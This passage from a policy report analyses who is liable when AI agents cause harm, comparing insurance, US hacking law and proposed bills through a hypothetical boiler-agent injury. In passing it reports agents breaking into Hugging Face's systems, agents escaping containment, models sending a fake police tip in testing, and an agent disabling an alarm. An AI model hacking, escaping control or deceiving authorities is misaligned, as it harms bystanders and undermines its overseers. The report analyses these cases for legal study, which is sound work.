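This works only if the insurer checks for the lock and adjusts the premium accordingly. If every vendor paid the same premium, insurance would remove what little reason the startup had to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, lists ways to counter it, such as making customers pay part of each loss, monitoring them, and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. He also lists insurers' past failures, including underpricing risks to win business and encouraging superficial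 compliance.

Trout thinks insurers can do much more to improve safety against catastrophes than against small risks and product accidents, where customers and ordinary liability already put pressure on companies. He would require the leading AI developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owned, because the risk would stay with that developer.

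Insurance cannot replace liability, because companies have little reason to insure against losses they don't have to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, criticises that report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause.

Insurance may also be hard to find. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A property manager's ordinary business policy might therefore not cover the tenant's burns. CSIS expects many businesses to avoid activities they cannot insure. That would reduce accidents but also keep businesses from adopting useful agents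 with good safeguards.

### Does liability make companies safer?

There is little direct evidence of how much more a company spends on safety before an accident because it could be sued, and the research Ramakrishnan cites does not measure this. That research found that private lawyers' investigations helped to start some car recalls, and that the damage a lawsuit did to a company's reputation deterred the company more than the money did. These findings suggest that lawsuits can expose dangerous products, and that a public finding of carelessness deters companies in addition to the damages they pay.

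Vaccines provide evidence that too much liability can discourage innovation. After Congress shielded American manufacturers from many lawsuits, vaccine research increased and several new vaccines reached the market, according to another study that Ramakrishnan cites. But vaccines produce unusually large benefits for people who don't buy them, so the same may not be true of a heating agent.

The evidence on insurance is mostly case studies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a standard precaution in the 2010s. Other pressures on companies may have contributed, and insurers can more easily check whether a customer uses a second login step than whether its AI agent will act safely.

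None of this research compares AI companies under different liability rules. Herbosch and Ramakrishnan reason mainly from economic theory and from how courts have treated other products, and Tsoy's results come from a mathematical model. The EU's new directive may allow a better test, because it will cover newly released software but not older products. But researchers will find it hard to separate the law's effect from other changes between generations of models.

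## American laws and proposals that divide liability

Federal law has no general rule about who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Members of Congress have proposed several, California has abolished one defence, and the Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Any federal bill not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The administration's preference for lawsuits

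Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior AI adviser, also thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

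Bessent's remark fits the manufacturer comparison, since it puts responsibility on whoever built the system, but it doesn't settle what a victim has to prove. Eastland found few precedents on who must pay for the damage a rogue agent causes or how careful its developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct a model to do.

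Courts could answer these questions case by case, but slowly. The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* came more than six years after the crash, and many cases settle or go to arbitration without setting a precedent.

The administration has also asked AI companies for safety commitments. On 29 September their executives signed a White House statement that Trump called "morally binding". A moral commitment gives an injured person no legal claim, but a court might treat it as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable care.

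Ten days later the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Anthropic had just revealed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. The task force did not say what would happen to a company that disobeyed.

### Why hacking law has trouble with agents

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A person can be guilty even if they were only reckless about the damage, but the break-in itself must be intentional. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

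No one at OpenAI told its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, so a prosecutor would struggle to find a person with the necessary intent. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators that the reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But while the law can attribute an employee's intentions to the employer, an AI agent's "intentions" may not count.

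Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks intent will become easier to prove. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company whose agent hacked somebody could say it didn't know this was possible, and that later companies act knowingly. That knowledge is good evidence of recklessness or negligence but weaker proof of intent, because a company can know that its agents might break into something without intending them to enter any particular computer. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not bring such a charge under the current statute.

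The Act also lets some victims sue for damages, but they face the same difficulty because they have to show that the defendant violated it. It expressly excludes civil claims for the negligent design of software, so a victim who wants to treat the agent as a badly designed product must sue under another law.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to close this gap by amending the hacking law. They announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 in a press release that Targeted News Service republished. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse described it in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* as a plan.

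The bill would create separate duties for operators and developers, both with civil and criminal penalties. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, sets out the conditions:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it.

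The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute either.

Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, a standard that is awkward to apply to software. A court would more naturally ask whether the operator was reckless in deploying the agent. Hawley described that test when he announced the plan, saying users would be liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

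The two accounts differ more over developers. Hawley spoke of "reckless design", but "should have known" is the language of negligence. A laboratory that never checked whether its agent could hack might not be found reckless, because it was unaware of the risk, but it could be liable for negligence because it didn't check. Negligence is the better test for compensating victims, since it doesn't reward ignorance. But Murphy has said that executives could face jail, and negligence is harder to defend as a test for imprisoning people because serious crimes usually require a guiltier state of mind than carelessness.

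A company that builds and runs its own agents, as OpenAI did in July, would owe both duties. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that agents in a hacking test could hack, so a case against it would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

The bill would do little for the boiler tenant. The property manager had given the agent access to the boiler's controls, and using permitted access badly is not what people ordinarily mean by hacking.

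### The Senate hearing of 30 September

The day before the announcement, Hawley had chaired a subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He used the product comparison, arguing that if a company makes an agent recklessly and it shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that he pushed for strict liability for developers. That goes further than his bill with Murphy, which would protect developers who had reasonable safeguards.

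Most of the other Republicans stayed closer to Trump's position. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked the witnesses about incident reporting. Among the Democrats, Andy Kim of New Jersey said that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut promoted a bill he sponsored with Hawley that would have the Energy Department test advanced models.

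Ohm told the subcommittee that existing law could already do a good deal, citing the flexibility of state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. But he also wanted Congress to amend the hacking statute so that consumers could sue both developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He wanted both to be strictly liable for serious injuries or deaths connected to such an attack, as LaCasse reports.

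These positions are consistent because judges are unlikely to impose strict liability on useful technology unless Congress tells them to. Ohm limits the rule to serious physical harm, so it would not cover most office agents. It also would not help the boiler tenant, whose injury did not come from a cyberattack.

The technical witnesses mostly recommended ways to find out what agents do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees during a model's development. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, asked for more public disclosure of models' abilities and of incidents. Both proposals would produce evidence that victims now struggle to get, though neither assigns liability.

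Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined Hawley's invitation to attend. OpenAI said that the invitation had arrived the previous Friday and that it supported federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), a U.S. Senate bill, is the most detailed attempt to apply the manufacturer comparison. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill draws partly on a model product-liability law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for states, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

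The bill treats every AI system as a product. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies one, so both the heating vendor and the laboratory would count. A victim could win against a developer in any of four ways:

| Claim | What the victim must prove, besides causation |
|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer did not take reasonable care, and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk |
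| Careless warnings | The developer did not give adequate instructions or warnings about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen |
| Broken promise | The system did not match an express warranty |
| Dangerous defect | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, however careful the developer was |

The careless-design claim closely follows the Restatement (Third). The victim does not need to propose an alternative design if the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable", and a court can sometimes infer a defect from the accident. The dangerous-defect claim looks easier to prove because the bill does not expressly require an alternative design for it. A developer would argue that victims should not be able to avoid that requirement by relabelling a careless-design claim, and judges would have to decide whether Congress meant to allow this.

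Two of the bill's provisions would change the outcome of disputes described earlier. Its definition of a design covers training data, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a laboratory could not argue that a harmful behavior was outside the design because nobody had planned it. The bill also counts financial and reputational injury as harm, which would remove the economic loss rule for claims under it. The café owner who lost $40,000 in sales could bring a claim without showing that any ovens were ruined.

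PocketOS might not be able to sue under the bill, because it is a company. The bill defines a "person" to include corporations, and one heading refers to "harm to business or consumer". But its enforcement section allows only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals to sue. Courts often read "individual" to mean a human being, so the sponsors would need to fix the wording if they want businesses to be able to sue.

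#### When the deployer pays

Deployers would mostly avoid liability. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it intentionally misused the system and caused the harm, or if it substantially modified the system. A modification would count as substantial only if it was deliberate, changed the system's purpose, function, design or use, and went beyond what the developer authorised or should have expected. This test resembles the EU's rule, except that a European court would normally also ask whether the change made the product more dangerous.

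The list does not include careless supervision. A property manager that ignored the agent for weeks has neither modified nor intentionally misused it. The tenant could probably still bring an ordinary negligence claim, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states keep stronger protections.

Durbin and Hawley's bill, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, would let a court hold a deployer liable in the developer's place when the developer is insolvent, outside the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. The deployer could be held liable even if it did nothing wrong, but it could then seek repayment from the developer. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge would have to dismiss a deployer that neither modified nor misused the system.

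The argument for this rule resembles Traynor's for holding the dealer liable in *Vandermark*, but it is weaker here because a dealer profits from selling the product, while a deployer may be an ordinary customer. The rule would still give customers a reason to buy from vendors with money or insurance. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint a representative in the United States who can accept legal papers, so that they are easier to sue.

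#### Limits on contracts

Under the bill, developers could not use their contracts with deployers to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm from a defective system. The same would apply to developers' and deployers' terms and conditions for users.

This would put Anysphere's liability cap at risk. A limit that low looks unreasonable if an agent can delete a company's records in seconds, though a court might accept a higher cap between two large businesses that had bargained over it. Arbitration clauses would also be vulnerable, because they stop a customer from going to court. Judges would have wide discretion in interpreting "unreasonably", and companies would probably litigate over it for years.

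### The CLAIM Act and liability despite care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Lawmakers use discussion drafts to collect comments before they introduce a bill. According to Stanciuc, the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

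Third parties such as the tenant have the strongest case for strict liability because they could not refuse the risk or negotiate over it. PocketOS chose its coding agent, so if strict liability protected only third parties, PocketOS would have to rely on its contracts.

Which companies pay depends heavily on the state of mind the law requires. The table compares intent, which current hacking law requires, with the standards in the two 2026 proposals. Each company is assumed to have built and run an agent that broke into a stranger's computer.

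| What the company did | Intent | Recklessness | Knew or should have known | Liability despite reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to break in | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Saw its agents escape twice and restarted them without better containment | Probably not liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Never checked whether the agent could hack | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable if its safeguards were inadequate | Liable |
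| Tested carefully and used reasonable safeguards | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

Only the last column helps the victim of a careful company. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability also applies there, and its force depends on what triggers liability. A developer would have little reason to make its model refuse ordinary questions if it had to pay only when its agent did something that would be wrongful for a person. The reason would be much stronger if it had to pay for every loss connected to an agent.

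### Drafts with a general duty of care

The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, would keep negligence as the standard and apply it more widely. It would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Unlike the AI LEAD Act, it would therefore apply to a property manager that supervised its agent badly.

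In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that included a duty of care. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Victims could end up worse off, because a federal duty of care would add little to the general duty that state tort law already imposes, while the override might remove state rules that help them.

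### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

This rules out the argument Air Canada made about its chatbot. A property manager in Los Angeles could not escape liability by saying that the agent had decided for itself to switch off the alarm, and neither could the vendor or the laboratory.

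The statute does not make anybody liable, though. A plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. Defendants keep their other defences, and can present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. AB 316 applies to both the driver and the manufacturer, so it does not favour either.

The banned argument is close to the permitted ones. A company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it may succeed by arguing that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent would do. Lawyers will rephrase the first argument as the second. Victims are still better off, because a dispute about foreseeability lets in evidence about earlier incidents, test results and warnings, while the banned defence would have let the company avoid discussing its own conduct.

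### The American Law Institute's project

Courts may get more detailed guidance from the American Law Institute, the association of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes the Restatements. In 2024 it began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld, who proposed the safe harbour for self-driving cars with good safety records. The project will produce Principles, which recommend what the law should be, instead of a Restatement, because a Restatement mainly summarises decided cases and courts have decided few about AI.

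Judges could adopt the project's rules on models and agents without an act of Congress, as the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's component rule in *Davis v. Komatsu*.

Drafts become the Institute's position only after its council and members approve them. Geistfeld's earlier work suggests some sympathy for product liability with a measurable safety standard, which would be hard to set for a general-purpose agent.

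### Objections from the industry's defenders

The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act promise to hold companies accountable "without stifling innovation" (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI*, Senator Josh Hawley's office). *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, counters that companies would divert time and money from keeping America ahead in AI to "bubble-wrapping" their tools.

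Some of that spending would be wasted, especially if juries demanded precautions that cost more than they save. But the objection leaves out the benefits. A $300 lock that prevents $4,500 of injuries also takes time and money, and it leaves the country better off.

Scott and Ernst's argument about China has a similar gap. A liability law would apply to American systems and to Chinese systems sold to Americans, so it would not put domestic companies at a disadvantage at home. It could still slow them down in markets abroad, where their competitors may face weaker rules.

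Reason is more persuasive about the AI LEAD Act's breadth. The bill covers emotional distress and any "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Those terms could apply to a chatbot's opinions, and the magazine notes that free-speech protection for AI companies is legally unclear. The sponsors state in the bill that it does not implicate expressive speech, but Congress cannot settle that constitutional question by statute. The problem is smaller for agents that take actions, such as sending a command to a boiler, because those actions are hard to describe as opinions.

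The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the victim sued afterwards. That would compensate more people, but it could not change how careful companies had been, and they would have had no chance to insure against the new claims.

Bailey raises a different objection to amending the hacking law, that such statutes should treat all technologies alike. A separate offence for AI agents could leave similar harm from ordinary software under a more lenient rule. A general offence of recklessly releasing software that breaks into computers would avoid that, though it might frighten security researchers who write such software for testing.

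### The texts compared and applied to the boiler

| Text | Side | Who is liable, and for what | State of mind | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Operator | Whoever gains unauthorised access | Intent | Nobody intended the access |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Both | Operators whose agents hack; developers without reasonable safeguards | Knowledge and recklessness for operators; "knew or should have known" for developers | Reasonable safeguards, for developers |
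| AI LEAD Act | Product | Developers of defective systems; deployers that modify or misuse them, or stand in for a developer | From none to negligence for developers; intent for misuse | No defect, or the deployer's modification caused the harm |
| CLAIM Act | Product | Developers whose agents cause harm | None | The agent did not cause the harm |
| Trump America AI Act | Both | Developers and deployers that fail to prevent foreseeable harm | Negligence | Reasonable care |
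| AB 316 | Both | Nobody new; it removes a defence | Depends on the claim | Any defence except the AI's autonomy |

Under the AI LEAD Act, the tenant would not have to argue about whether the heating agent is a product. She could sue the vendor for careless design and offer the $300 lock as the reasonable alternative. To win against the laboratory as well, she would need similar evidence about the model. Because the property manager used the agent for its intended purpose and did not alter it, the court would have to dismiss the manager from the federal claim if the vendor could pay. The tenant would then have to rely on state law to recover from the manager for its missing approvals.

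If the vendor is the startup with only $200,000, and the tenant cannot prove that the laboratory's model was defective, the manager could have to stand in for the vendor and pay the whole $5 million. After recovering the startup's $200,000, it would still lose $4.8 million. It would bear that loss even if it had required approval for every change to the alarm, so the rule would treat a careful customer much like a German keeper whenever its supplier could not pay.

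If the building were in California, AB 316 would apply, and it works differently. If the tenant sued for negligence, no defendant could argue that the agent had acted alone. A manager that had not required approvals would have to argue that they were not worth $2,000 a year, or that they would not have prevented the accident, and on the earlier figures it would lose both arguments. If the manager had required approvals and an employee had reviewed them properly, it could show that it had taken reasonable care, and the tenant would lose her claim against it.
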